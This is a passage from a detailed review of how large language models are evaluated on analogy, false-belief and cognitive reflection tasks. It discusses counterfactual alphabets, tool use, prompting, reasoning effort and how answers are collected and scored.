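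In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) changed only the alphabet and kept each step at one place along it. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and also made up alphabets of symbols. People's accuracy stayed roughly constant, but the accuracy of the three GPT models fell when letters moved and fell sharply again with symbols. Across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one, people averaged 75.3 percent, GPT-3 (2022) 48.8 percent, GPT-3.5 (June 2023) 35.0 percent and GPT-4 (June 2023) 45.2 percent. These averages understate the gap on the unfamiliar alphabets, because the models did best on the ordinary one.

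The models also did worse than people on problems using the ordinary alphabet, contrary to what Webb and colleagues had found. GPT-3's scores on the original problems were similar in both studies, but Lewis and Mitchell's paid online participants were more accurate than the Los Angeles students in Webb and colleagues' study. Whether GPT-3 reached human level therefore depended partly on which people took the test.

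The human advantage was also smaller on harder puzzles. In their longer study, Lewis and Mitchell added complications such as doubling every letter or reversing the string. With one complication, people averaged 35.8 percent and GPT-4 averaged 27.1 percent.

### GPT-4 with code

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the new puzzles require a model to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. That takes precise counting, which language models were known to be bad at. In their view, the rearranged alphabet had added counting as an auxiliary demand, so the models' failures revealed little about their ability to reason by analogy.

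To test this, they used Hodel and West's alphabet and a version of GPT-4 (January 2024) that could write and run programs. Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7 percent of the problems. With code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the people they tested. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) posted the first version of the reply under the same title. In that version, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with one-place steps and 30 of 60 with two-place steps.

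GPT-4 typically wrote a program that looked up the position of each letter. In the item above, b f z t → b f z n becomes 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, and p d i c becomes 21 22 23 24. Raising the last number by one gives 25, the position of s. Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or told it that positions mattered.

The 2024 comparison varied more than access to code. GPT-4 without code ran at temperature 0 and had to give only its answer. GPT-4 with code ran at temperature 1 and could write out its reasoning, and Webb and colleagues generated a new reply whenever it declined to answer. The 2025 version addresses much of this problem. When Webb and colleagues told the GPT-4 that could run code not to do so, it scored 22.5 percent, almost the same as GPT-4 without code. Letting GPT-4 without code reason in words helped somewhat, but it still did reliably worse than both people and GPT-4 with code.

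Contamination is unlikely to explain the improvement. This version of GPT-4 had training data up to December 2023, which could have included the problems Hodel and West had already published. But when Webb and colleagues shuffled the alphabet again, it did about equally well using code.

In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 with code failed nine of the ten sequence-extension problems with two-place steps. In those nine, it assumed that the step was one place instead of using code to measure it. It did use code to measure the step in the one problem it got right. This fits the counting explanation, although GPT-4 could have measured the step every time.

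Knowing the positions did not always help. GPT-4 with code solved none of the 20 problems that required fixing a sequence and only 6 of the 20 that required sorting. Most of its answers to the fixing problems followed some other valid rule. For example, when a b c w e becomes a b c d e, the rule could be to correct the wrong letter or to move the fourth letter back 19 places in the alphabet. Turning letters into numbers may even make the model more likely to use the second rule.

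### An obstacle or part of the analogy?

Lewis and Mitchell deny that the puzzles require counting. A solver can see that s comes after c without knowing that c is the fictional alphabet's 24th letter. The solver only needs to apply the ideas of "next" and "previous" to a new order, which is the ability Lewis and Mitchell created the new alphabets to test.

They also gave GPT-4 (June 2023) a symbol alphabet and asked directly which symbol came before or after a given one, and it was right all 36 times. Trouble finding neighbours in a new order therefore can't explain why the GPT models did badly on the symbol analogies, which used only the successor and predecessor rules.

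As a different check, Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 (January 2024) how many places apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet. The correct answer was always between −2 and 2, but GPT-4 gave it only 10.8 percent of the time.

These results are compatible because Lewis and Mitchell supplied the relation ("next") and asked for the letter, whereas Webb and colleagues supplied two letters and asked for the relation. To solve an analogy, a model has to do both, first discovering that n follows t and then finding what follows c. GPT-4 was good at the second step and apparently poor at the first, at least when it had to express the relation as a number.

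Discovering the relation is probably relevant to analogy. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the failures on new alphabets to retrieval, abstraction and re-representation, which it treats as parts of analogical reasoning. Webb and colleagues say that the code turned an unfamiliar problem into a more familiar one about numbers, and point out that people also solve problems by re-representing them. If re-representation is part of analogical reasoning, the code contributed to the reasoning as well as removing an obstacle.

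GPT-4 wrote the program itself and still had to find a rule in the numbers and apply it to another string. Its success is good evidence against the claim that it could only solve puzzles like those in its training data. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-4 could do without a tool, and Lewis and Mitchell's claim was about models answering a simple prompt without one.

### A control that would separate the two

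A better control would supply the missing information without letting the model run code, much as the SCALPEL study wrote missing steps into false-belief stories. Each problem could appear in four versions:

- the shuffled alphabet alone;
- the alphabet with a list of neighbours, such as "n comes after t";
- the alphabet with every letter's position written beside it;
- the alphabet with the rule stated in words, so that the model only has to apply it.

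If the list of neighbours raised accuracy to the level of the ordinary alphabet, the obstacle would be looking up the order. If only the numbered positions did, the familiar number format would account for some of the gain. A model that failed even with the rule stated would have trouble carrying it out, whether or not it could discover the rule. Scoring each letter separately would also help, because a wrong answer can still preserve much of the pattern. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a small Gemma model attempted predecessor problems in the ordinary alphabet after two examples. It got the unchanged last letter right every time but the changed first letter only 23.6 percent of the time.

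Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) came closest to this control in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* They tested 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024 on short analogies that used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. The table gives average accuracy.

| Test-taker | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
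| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did well with both real alphabets and badly with symbols, just as it did on the analogies, so trouble with the order of the symbols could explain its lower analogy score. Claude did about equally well on these questions in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score fell by 22 percentage points between Latin and symbols. GPT-4o answered them well in Greek but still lost 22 points on the Greek analogies. Trouble with the order therefore does not fully explain the drops for Claude and GPT-4o.

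Still, answering a question about one letter is easier than finding and applying a rule, sometimes two, in a single reply. The models could write at most ten tokens, which left almost no room for intermediate steps. Stevenson and colleagues did not add the letters' neighbours or positions to the analogy prompts, so the models might have done better with that help.

### The puzzles in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the shuffled-alphabet problems from the reply. Each model answered 600 problems with one-place steps and 600 with two-place steps.

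| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Webb and colleagues' human participants averaged 51.5 percent with two-place steps, so four of the five models scored higher than they did. Failure on a rearranged alphabet is therefore not a general limit of language models. But these scores don't show why GPT-4 failed, because Long and colleagues did not compare runs with and without code or supply the letters' neighbours or positions. A model could also work out the positions in a long chain of thought, without running a program.

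Several models still do poorly on problems that involve fixing a sequence. With two-place steps, Qwen3.8-27B solved 3 percent of these problems, but about 75 percent of the other five types on average. Kimi-K3 solved 48 percent of the sequence-fixing problems and GLM-5.3 solved 7 percent. GPT-4 with code had failed every problem of this type, mostly by following another valid rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer, so some of the newer models' answers that were marked wrong may also follow another valid rule.

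The problems had also been public for more than two years before this test, and they all use the same shuffled alphabet, so GPT-5.4 may have seen them in training. Shuffling the alphabet again, as Webb and colleagues did in 2024, would be an easy way to check.

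## Instructions, examples and time to reason

GPT-4 did much better on the same rearranged-alphabet puzzles once it could run code. Scores on the same item can also shift with smaller changes, such as asking the model to reason first, showing it a solved example, or using a model that reasons at length by default.

Written steps can help because a model can use them in computing the rest of its reply. For example, once it has written that Sarah was out when her sister took the shoes, it can more easily conclude that Sarah still expects them under her dress. But a wrong step also stays in the text and can lead the model to a wrong answer.

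### Asking for steps and forbidding them

Hagendorff and colleagues tested GPT-3-davinci-003 (2022) on their new versions of the cognitive reflection test. The model normally answered in a few words and got 5 percent right. When the prompt ended with "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", it wrote out its reasoning every time and got 28 percent right. Tempting wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 percent of responses, but other wrong answers rose from 15 to 43 percent, because the model often chose a poor method or made mistakes in carrying it out.

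The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning without being asked, so Hagendorff and colleagues also told them to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. ChatGPT-4 (2023) fell from 95 to 88 percent correct, and ChatGPT-3.5 (2022) showed no reliable change. Both models could usually answer such questions directly, so written steps account for little of their lead over GPT-3-davinci-003.

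### Four prompts for the same sixteen stories

The four prompts that Moghaddam and Honey used with the story about Sarah's shoes had very different effects on different models. Some figures below are approximate because they are calculated from reported gains over the plain prompt.

| Model | Plain prompt | "Let's think step by step" | Two worked examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | about 68% | no gain | no gain | no gain |
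| text-davinci-003 (2022) | about 63% | some gain | slightly more | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) | about 50% | about 56% | about 75% | 91% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 79% | about 89% | slightly more | 100% |

With the plain prompt, the oldest model beat two newer ones, but Moghaddam and Honey don't take this as a sign that it reasoned better. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost most of its points by replying that the story did not contain enough information, which the researchers marked as wrong. The oldest model made more logical errors but gave definite answers. Both worked examples end in a definite answer, so part of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 41-point gain may come from learning that the test requires one.

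The 125 people who took the same test averaged 87 percent, but under harder conditions. They had 18 seconds to read each story, which disappeared before the question came up, and they saw no worked examples. Moghaddam and Honey warn against comparing the models' scores directly with people's. People might also have gained less than the models from the same help, since Yax, Anlló and Palminteri found that changes to the prompt helped models more than people.

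### How much the prompt gives away

Some instructions reveal more about the answer than a request to think step by step does. Hagendorff and colleagues gave GPT-3-davinci-003 questions containing false assumptions, such as the one that places the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The model caught 18 percent of the false assumptions without extra instructions and 54 percent when first told to "check the question for invalid assumptions". Because all 50 questions contained a false assumption, a model that objected to every question would have got full marks. Adding questions without false assumptions would show whether the instruction made the model more careful or just more inclined to object.

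*PICTURE* (2026) describes a prompt that has the model write down what each character does not know. The prompt improved results on false-belief tasks by 7.3 percent over earlier prompts without examples. Failing to notice that a character missed some facts is a common cause of error on these tasks, so the prompt tells the model to take a step that the test is partly meant to measure. The model still has to work out what those facts are.

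A model can learn a shortcut from worked examples as well as a method. On the questions about tailoring jackets, which a model can solve by repeating a number, two solved examples raised GPT-3-davinci-003's accuracy from 2 to 92 percent. On questions like the one about the cave filling with bats, where the answer is one unit less than the total time, seven examples were needed to raise its accuracy from 12 to 92 percent.

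Moghaddam and Honey's examples both end in "no", and both argue that someone who missed a change doesn't know about it. A model that copied the "no" would get half of the 16 stories wrong. Copying the argument would also fail in some of them. In one, Nathan moves Susie's car into the garage during the night to make room for his minivan, and the question is whether she sees the minivan in the driveway when she wakes up. The answer is yes, even though she was asleep when it arrived. GPT-4 got every story right with the full prompt, so it was not just copying the examples' argument.

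They also varied the worked examples, testing three pairs on the stories that each model had mostly or always failed with the plain prompt (four for GPT-4 and six for text-davinci-003). One pair was about beliefs, another about out-of-date maps and photographs, and the third about everyday consequences, such as whether a roommate will have her own lunch after Lucy takes it by mistake. All three pairs raised both models' accuracy.

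The photograph examples are a weaker control than they seem, because Sahin and colleagues later found that a language model uses largely the same components to handle outdated photographs and outdated beliefs. The lunch example is more convincing because it contains no outdated record. Four and six stories are too few to show which examples help most, but the results make it unlikely that the models improved only by copying an argument about beliefs. The three pairs share the same form, a few sentences of reasoning followed by a verdict.

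Examples don't always help. Moghaddam and Honey also tried the belief examples on eight stories that require inference but not reasoning about beliefs. According to The Decoder, text-davinci-002 scored 98 percent on these without help and did worse with the examples.

Adding examples also means choosing how to format them. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. But *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that examples made every tested model less sensitive to the prompt on the ARC question set, and that the first example made the largest difference for most models. An example can show what kind of answer the researcher wants, which a question alone may leave unclear.

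### Better prompts or just another try?

In an informal 2023 test, two researchers gave GPT-4 (March 2023) questions from ToMi, a collection of stilted stories about people entering rooms and moving objects. An earlier team had reported a score of about 70 percent with multiple-choice questions and no examples. When the two researchers asked for written reasoning and revised the prompt to prevent mistakes they had noticed, GPT-4 scored about 81 percent.

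The researchers read GPT-4's reasoning for 68 answers marked wrong out of 350 and decided that the answer key was mistaken in 27 cases. Without those 27 questions, accuracy was 87 percent. This figure probably overstates GPT-4's accuracy, because the researchers did not check for mistakes in the key among the answers marked right.

Some of the other errors seemed to come from absurd settings, such as a cupboard in a crawl space. The researchers replaced the names of people and places with single letters, reran the questions GPT-4 had missed, and reported that accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. But they had also found that GPT-4 often changed its answers at temperature 0. When they reran 20 of the missed questions ten times each with the prompt unchanged, it got 48 percent right. At that rate, rerunning all 41 genuine misses with the original prompts would have fixed about 20 and raised accuracy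 to about 93 percent. More than half of the apparent benefit of using letters could therefore have come from retrying only the questions GPT-4 had missed. To measure the benefit properly, they would have had to rerun every question in both versions.

### Ullman's alterations with thinking on and off

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested whether reasoning models do better on altered stories. It used new stories based on the principles behind Ullman's, because the originals might have been in newer models' training data. In one new story, Jake puts children's toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it himself and then reads the label, "nike shoes". In another, a friend has told Jake to ignore the label.

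They tested four reasoning models: Claude, GPT-5 (2025), DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and Grok 3 mini (2025). Claude was the only one whose reasoning they could turn off completely, so they tested it with reasoning on and off. Their results cover seven alterations with two questions each. All models did badly on two of the seven, one with transparent containers and one with an object lying on things instead of in them. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

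| Model | Five other alterations (10 questions) | Transparent containers, and "on" instead of "in" (4 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking on | 1.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 0 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Claude, thinking off | 0.70 | 0 |

On an ordinary false-belief story, Claude scored 1.0 in both modes, so thinking made a difference only when the stories departed from the familiar plot. The size of that difference depends on the scoring, which gave full marks if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and half marks if the reasoning came close or if the model switched between a right and a wrong answer with a proper explanation.

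With thinking off, Claude got half marks on six of the ten questions and full marks on the other four. It would score 0.4 if half marks counted as failures and 1.0 if they counted as successes. In the story about Jake's own label, it first answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. The researchers then asked "Why?", and Claude replied that Jake would remember putting the toys in. This question gives the model a second attempt and may suggest that its first answer was wrong, although it adds no information about the story. With thinking on, the researchers did not ask "Why?", because Claude's reasoning served as the explanation. Half marks therefore make the gap between the two modes look smaller than it might if only first answers counted.

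The sample is also very small, with only ten questions about five stories. Claude did worse without thinking on four of the stories and equally well on the fifth. If thinking had no effect, all four differences would still favor the same condition by chance one time in eight.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that thinking makes models more robust without giving them a new kind of reasoning. Claude's correction after "Why?" fits this view, since Claude could evidently reach the right answer without a long chain of thought. A firmer test would be to ask the model each question many times with thinking off and count how often it answers correctly. Thinking would be improving reliability if the model regularly answered correctly without it, and adding something the model otherwise lacked if the model never did.

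### Two stories that nearly every model failed

In the story with transparent containers, Adu puts a flower in a clear plastic bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to an aquarium and leaves. Adu returns and enters the room, and the text states that he doesn't know what happened there while he was away. The model has to answer where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The other story has the same plot, except that the flower moves from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase.

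De Haan and colleagues expect the model to realise that Adu sees the flower in its new place as soon as he looks in that direction. They suggest that models fail because the task requires picturing the scene, which comes naturally to people. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point about Ullman's original story, noting that a model that learns only from language has never seen a transparent bag.

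However, neither story says that Adu looks around or notices the flower. In both, the last sentence before the questions stresses what he doesn't know. A reader could reasonably think the questions are about what Adu expects as he comes through the door, in which case the old place is correct. Someone who had already spotted the flower also wouldn't need to look for it. In its reasoning summary for the chest story, Claude called Adu's ignorance the key point, so it gave a lot of weight to the sentence that makes the expected answer doubtful. It then called the story a classic false-belief task, which suggests that it was also following the familiar plot.

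The sentence about ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because it also appears in a story in which Lin phones Adu about the move, and every reasoning model got full marks on that story. Difficulty with picturing a scene isn't a complete explanation either, because the models did well on a story about a see-through shoe box. Both stories include an explicit step that the flower stories leave to the reader. In the first, it is that Adu believes Lin, and in the second, that you can see what is inside the box. Similarly, GPT-4 (June 2023) improved when Pi and colleagues wrote that Anna recognises what is in the container.

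The simplest way to check the expected answers would be to give the stories to people, which De Haan and colleagues did not do. Adding that Adu looks around the room, or removing the sentence about what he doesn't know, would also help. If models still named the old place after both changes, it would be much harder to attribute the failure to the text. With the stories as written, the scores of zero are weak evidence of a gap in theory of mind.

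Some of the other questions are unclear too. In one story, Jake can't read, and the question is which way he will turn at a road sign. The story doesn't give enough information to answer this. GPT-5 got no marks for that question.

### When more reasoning changes the errors

De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's published results on a reworded version of ToMi, which includes both false-belief questions and true-belief questions, where the character is not mistaken. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and o3-mini (2025) are reasoning models with adjustable effort, while GPT-4o (2024) is not a reasoning model.

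| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |

More reasoning effort did not change o3-mini's average score. The model became much better at recognising when characters held false beliefs, but worse by the same amount at recognising when they held true ones, as if it increasingly treated every character as mistaken. A test with only false-belief questions would have shown an improvement from 62.5 percent to a nearly perfect score. The results for o1 are more encouraging because higher effort raised its true-belief score by 12 points and hardly changed its false-belief score. Still, both models did worse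 than GPT-4o on true beliefs, so it is hard to call this a general gain in robustness.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, argue that long reasoning can harm theory of mind. They compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones on three sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and slightly worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations. The third set, HiToM, includes questions about what one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks, and even longer chains. On HiToM, the accuracy of o3 (2025) fell from 83.8 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 69.3 percent at the highest.

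A limit on the length of replies may explain much of that drop. Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens, which is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where the cap would have cut them off. Qwen3-8B (2025) scored 48.1 percent when it reasoned freely, but 70.6 percent when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. This would be expected if many of its longer replies had ended before reaching an answer. Gong and colleagues interpret the same pattern as models reaching correct conclusions and then abandoning them as they continue to reason. Rerunning the test with a much higher cap would show which explanation is right.

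The cap is less likely to explain the results on ToMATO, where long replies and errors were less closely linked. The non-reasoning models' advantage there was at most six percentage points. A moderate amount of reasoning also helped on HiToM. When the prompt asked DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, for a chain of thought, its accuracy rose from 66.5 to 72.3 percent.

### Do reasoning models still depend on the prompt?

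Much larger tests of the effect of instructions come from outside psychology. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models questions from the Law School Admission Test, which covers logical reasoning and reading comprehension. The first of three prompts asked only for the answer. The second told the model to act as an expert instructor and gave it a detailed method for eliminating wrong options. The third told the model to reply with a single letter. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on 1,037 questions from older tests.

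| Model | Simple request | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B (2025) | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B (2025) | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% |

None of the eight models' overall scores differed reliably between prompts. The last model in the table is a small one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It had appeared very sensitive to the prompt on a separate test of 77 questions, scoring 53, 60 and 70 percent with different prompts, but the difference disappeared in the larger set.

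However, a model's average score can stay steady while many of its answers change. When Ku shuffled the answer options, the two small models switched between right and wrong on 25 to 30 percent of the questions, about equally often in each direction. The six larger models switched on 0.5 to 6.2 percent. But even when the prompt stayed the same, the small models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 35 to 45 percent of the questions, so most of their switching after the shuffle may be chance.

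Turning off reasoning lowered GPT-5's score from 98.8 to 95.5 percent and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9 to 95.4 percent. Claude's loss was almost entirely in logical reasoning. The letter-only prompt did so little harm because it shortens only the visible reply, and a reasoning model can work through the problem before that reply begins. The same prompt would force an older model such as GPT-3-davinci-003 to answer without writing out any steps.

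These results probably carry over to other clear multiple-choice questions. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also found seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, less sensitive to the choice among 12 prompt templates than earlier work had suggested. But Ku changed only the instructions and the order of the options, not the facts in the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes leading models' performance on theory-of-mind tests as brittle when the test format changes slightly. A model can perform consistently across instructions and still misread an altered story, as the reasoning models may have done with Adu's flower.

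## How the answer is collected and scored

A model can get a low score on a test because of how the researcher collects or marks its replies. In the cat story, John leaves the cat in the basket and Mark moves it to the box. A researcher can test where the model expects John to look in three ways:

- end the story with "John will look for the cat in the" and compare the probabilities of "basket" and "box" as the next word;
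- ask where John will look, and mark whatever the model writes;
- ask the same question with two numbered options, and see which number the model picks.

Companies often don't give access to their strongest models' probabilities, so most studies that compare output probabilities test open-weight models.

### Probabilities and direct questions

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared these methods for testing models' knowledge of English. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "are" should be more probable than "is". A researcher can give the model only those words and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", or include the words in a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

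The study tested three Flan-T5 models (2022), with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a sensible and an absurd ending (such as "the archer released the arrow" or "the archer released the interview"), judge whether a single sentence was good English, and pick the better of two sentences. Reading the models' probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words best when the prompt described it as a helpful writing assistant.

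The models' answers matched their own probabilities less closely when the question was less like plain continuation. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when choosing the better of two sentences shown together than when judging each sentence separately.

Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. But they used no worked examples, and they could not test chat models because OpenAI did not release those models' probabilities. Models with more training in answering questions might show a smaller gap between what they know and how they answer.

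### Auxiliary demands

Understanding a question and reporting an answer are auxiliary demands if the test is meant to measure something else. Psychologists who study children have long had to deal with these demands. Infants of six to nine months look at objects when someone names them, well before they can say the names themselves, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

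Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish such demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder. Turning the sums into word problems adds an auxiliary demand, even if the numbers stay the same. Hu and Frank compared a more and a less demanding format for each of four abilities:

| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
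|---|---|---|
| Analogies between rows of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers |
| Cognitive reflection questions | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and the tempting answer |
| Word prediction | Answer a question about the next word | Read the word's probability |
| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

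Hu and Frank tested 13 base models, which are trained only to continue text, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Scores were generally lower in the more demanding formats, and the gap tended to be smaller for larger models. This trend was statistically reliable for every ability except cognitive reflection, and the Pythia family mostly did not show it. They also tested OLMo 7B (2024) at ten points in its training. On the digit analogies, the model learned to favour the right option before it could reliably write the right digits.

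Guessing could explain part of the pattern. A model that guesses is right half the time when choosing between the correct and the tempting price, but almost never when writing a price itself. Guessing alone would therefore produce a gap, largest in the weakest models. The grammar task avoids this problem because guessing scores 50 percent in both formats. The gap also shrank with model size on that task, although the evidence was weaker (p = 0.046).

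The cognitive reflection questions also show that a less demanding format can overstate a model's ability. Small models slightly favored the correct price over the tempting one, while larger models strongly favored the tempting one. But the small models were much more likely to write some other answer, like the smallest models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) added planning and acting, a demand that matters more for newer models. It paired false-belief questions with action tasks that had the same structure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) had about an eighth the odds of passing the action tasks that it had of answering the questions correctly. At that ratio, a model that got 90 percent of the questions right would pass about 54 percent of the action tasks. GPT-5 (2025) did about equally well on both. Researchers can disagree about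 whether planning is an auxiliary demand, as they can about counting in the rearranged alphabet. Planning is auxiliary if the test is meant to measure whether a model understands beliefs, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model can use that understanding.

### "Thinks" or "goes to get"

Probabilities also depend on which sentence the model completes, as Trott and colleagues found with "thinks" and "looks for". *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same 12 stories and compared endings such as "thinks the book is in the" and "goes to get the book from the". The table gives the accuracy of four OLMo 2 base models. In the true-belief stories, the character sees the object move.

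| Parameters | False belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 75% | 77% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 4% | 69% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 54% | 19% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 83% | 35% | 75% |

With the ending "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model scored nearly perfectly on false-belief stories, but it also favoured the old place in 81 percent of true-belief stories, in which the character had watched the move. With "goes to get", it favoured the old place in 54 percent of false-belief stories and only 10 percent of true-belief ones. Its answers therefore depended far more on what the character had seen with "goes to get", even though its false-belief score was lower.

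Kouwenhoven and colleagues also suspect that "thinks" suggests a false belief, an association the models could have learned from ordinary text. To test this, they measured the difference in OLMo 2 7B Instruct's internal activity between the two endings. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it read stories that ended with "goes to get". Its accuracy rose on false beliefs and fell on true ones, as it would if "thinks" had been used.

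Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions weakened the effect of the verb, while training for reasoning strengthened it. However, Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to each place directly after the story, so the reasoning models could not write a chain of thought first.

### The wording of the options

Multiple choice makes marking easier, but the wording of the options can affect the score. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained some models on English text and others on a Spanish translation of it, so both groups should have learned the same facts. They then tested each group in its own language on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. When the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to each option's text, the English model with 1 billion parameters scored 71.6 percent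 and the Spanish one 66.3 percent. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent.

Janeiro and colleagues attribute the five-point gap to phrasing. The written answers are weak support for this, because they had to match a reference exactly, which could hide a real difference. In a second, more direct experiment, replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised the English models' accuracy by about 8 to 14 points, and replacing only the wrong options lowered it by about 12 or 13. The method itself produces part of this effect, since an option with up to six wordings has more chances to score highly. When every option could use its most probable wording, the gap between models with the same training content fell below one point.

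Comparing the probabilities of the options would make the results of some psychological tests meaningless. In the Linda problem, the statement that she is a bank teller and a feminist can begin with the same words as the statement that she is a bank teller. The longer text's probability is then the shorter text's probability multiplied by that of the added words, so it can never be higher, and every model would pass whatever it had learned about probability. Dividing the log probability by length removes this guarantee, but the result then depends on how predictable the extra words are. Hu and Frank averaged over tokens in the cognitive reflection test because the answers differed in length.

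### The faux pas test

In 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B a set of theory-of-mind tests, using 15 separate chats per test. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on every test except the faux pas test, which is about unintentionally tactless remarks.

In one story, Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The researchers asked whether anyone had said something they should not have, and what it was. They then asked a factual question about the story and, last, whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The score depended on the last question, and the expected answer was no in every story.

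GPT-4 recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but often replied that it was unclear whether Lisa knew, which the scoring rule counted as wrong. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker had known. Llama 2, the weakest model on the other tests, answered every question correctly in 14 of its 15 runs.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's errors. It might have failed to infer that Lisa did not know, considered this possibility without judging it more likely than the alternative, or judged it more likely but not committed to an answer. When they reworded the question to ask whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved, but still missed about 9 percent of the items.

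They conclude that GPT-4 was being overcautious. The result does show that GPT-4 can make the inference. It is less clear that it had already done so when it answered the original question, because the new wording asks it to compare the two possibilities.

The new question also shared a flaw with the old one. The correct answer was always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get full marks. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of the first version objected that the correct answers never varied. When the reviewer asked GPT-4, without giving it any story, whether someone in the story had said something they should not have, it nearly always said yes. That tendency could explain GPT-4's success on the first question about each story. But GPT-4 also tended to say yes when the reviewer asked, again without a story, whether it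 was more likely that a character knew. That is the wrong answer for the faux pas stories, so a tendency to say yes can't explain GPT-4's success on the likelihood question.

As a further control, Strachan and colleagues wrote three versions of six new stories and gave them to the models and to 900 people. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker did not know, in another it suggested that the speaker did know, and in the neutral version it suggested neither. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction in both non-neutral versions, so it was using the stories. It was still more cautious than people, giving an unsure answer to 42 of 90 neutral items (47 percent), compared with 28 of 303 (9 percent) for people.

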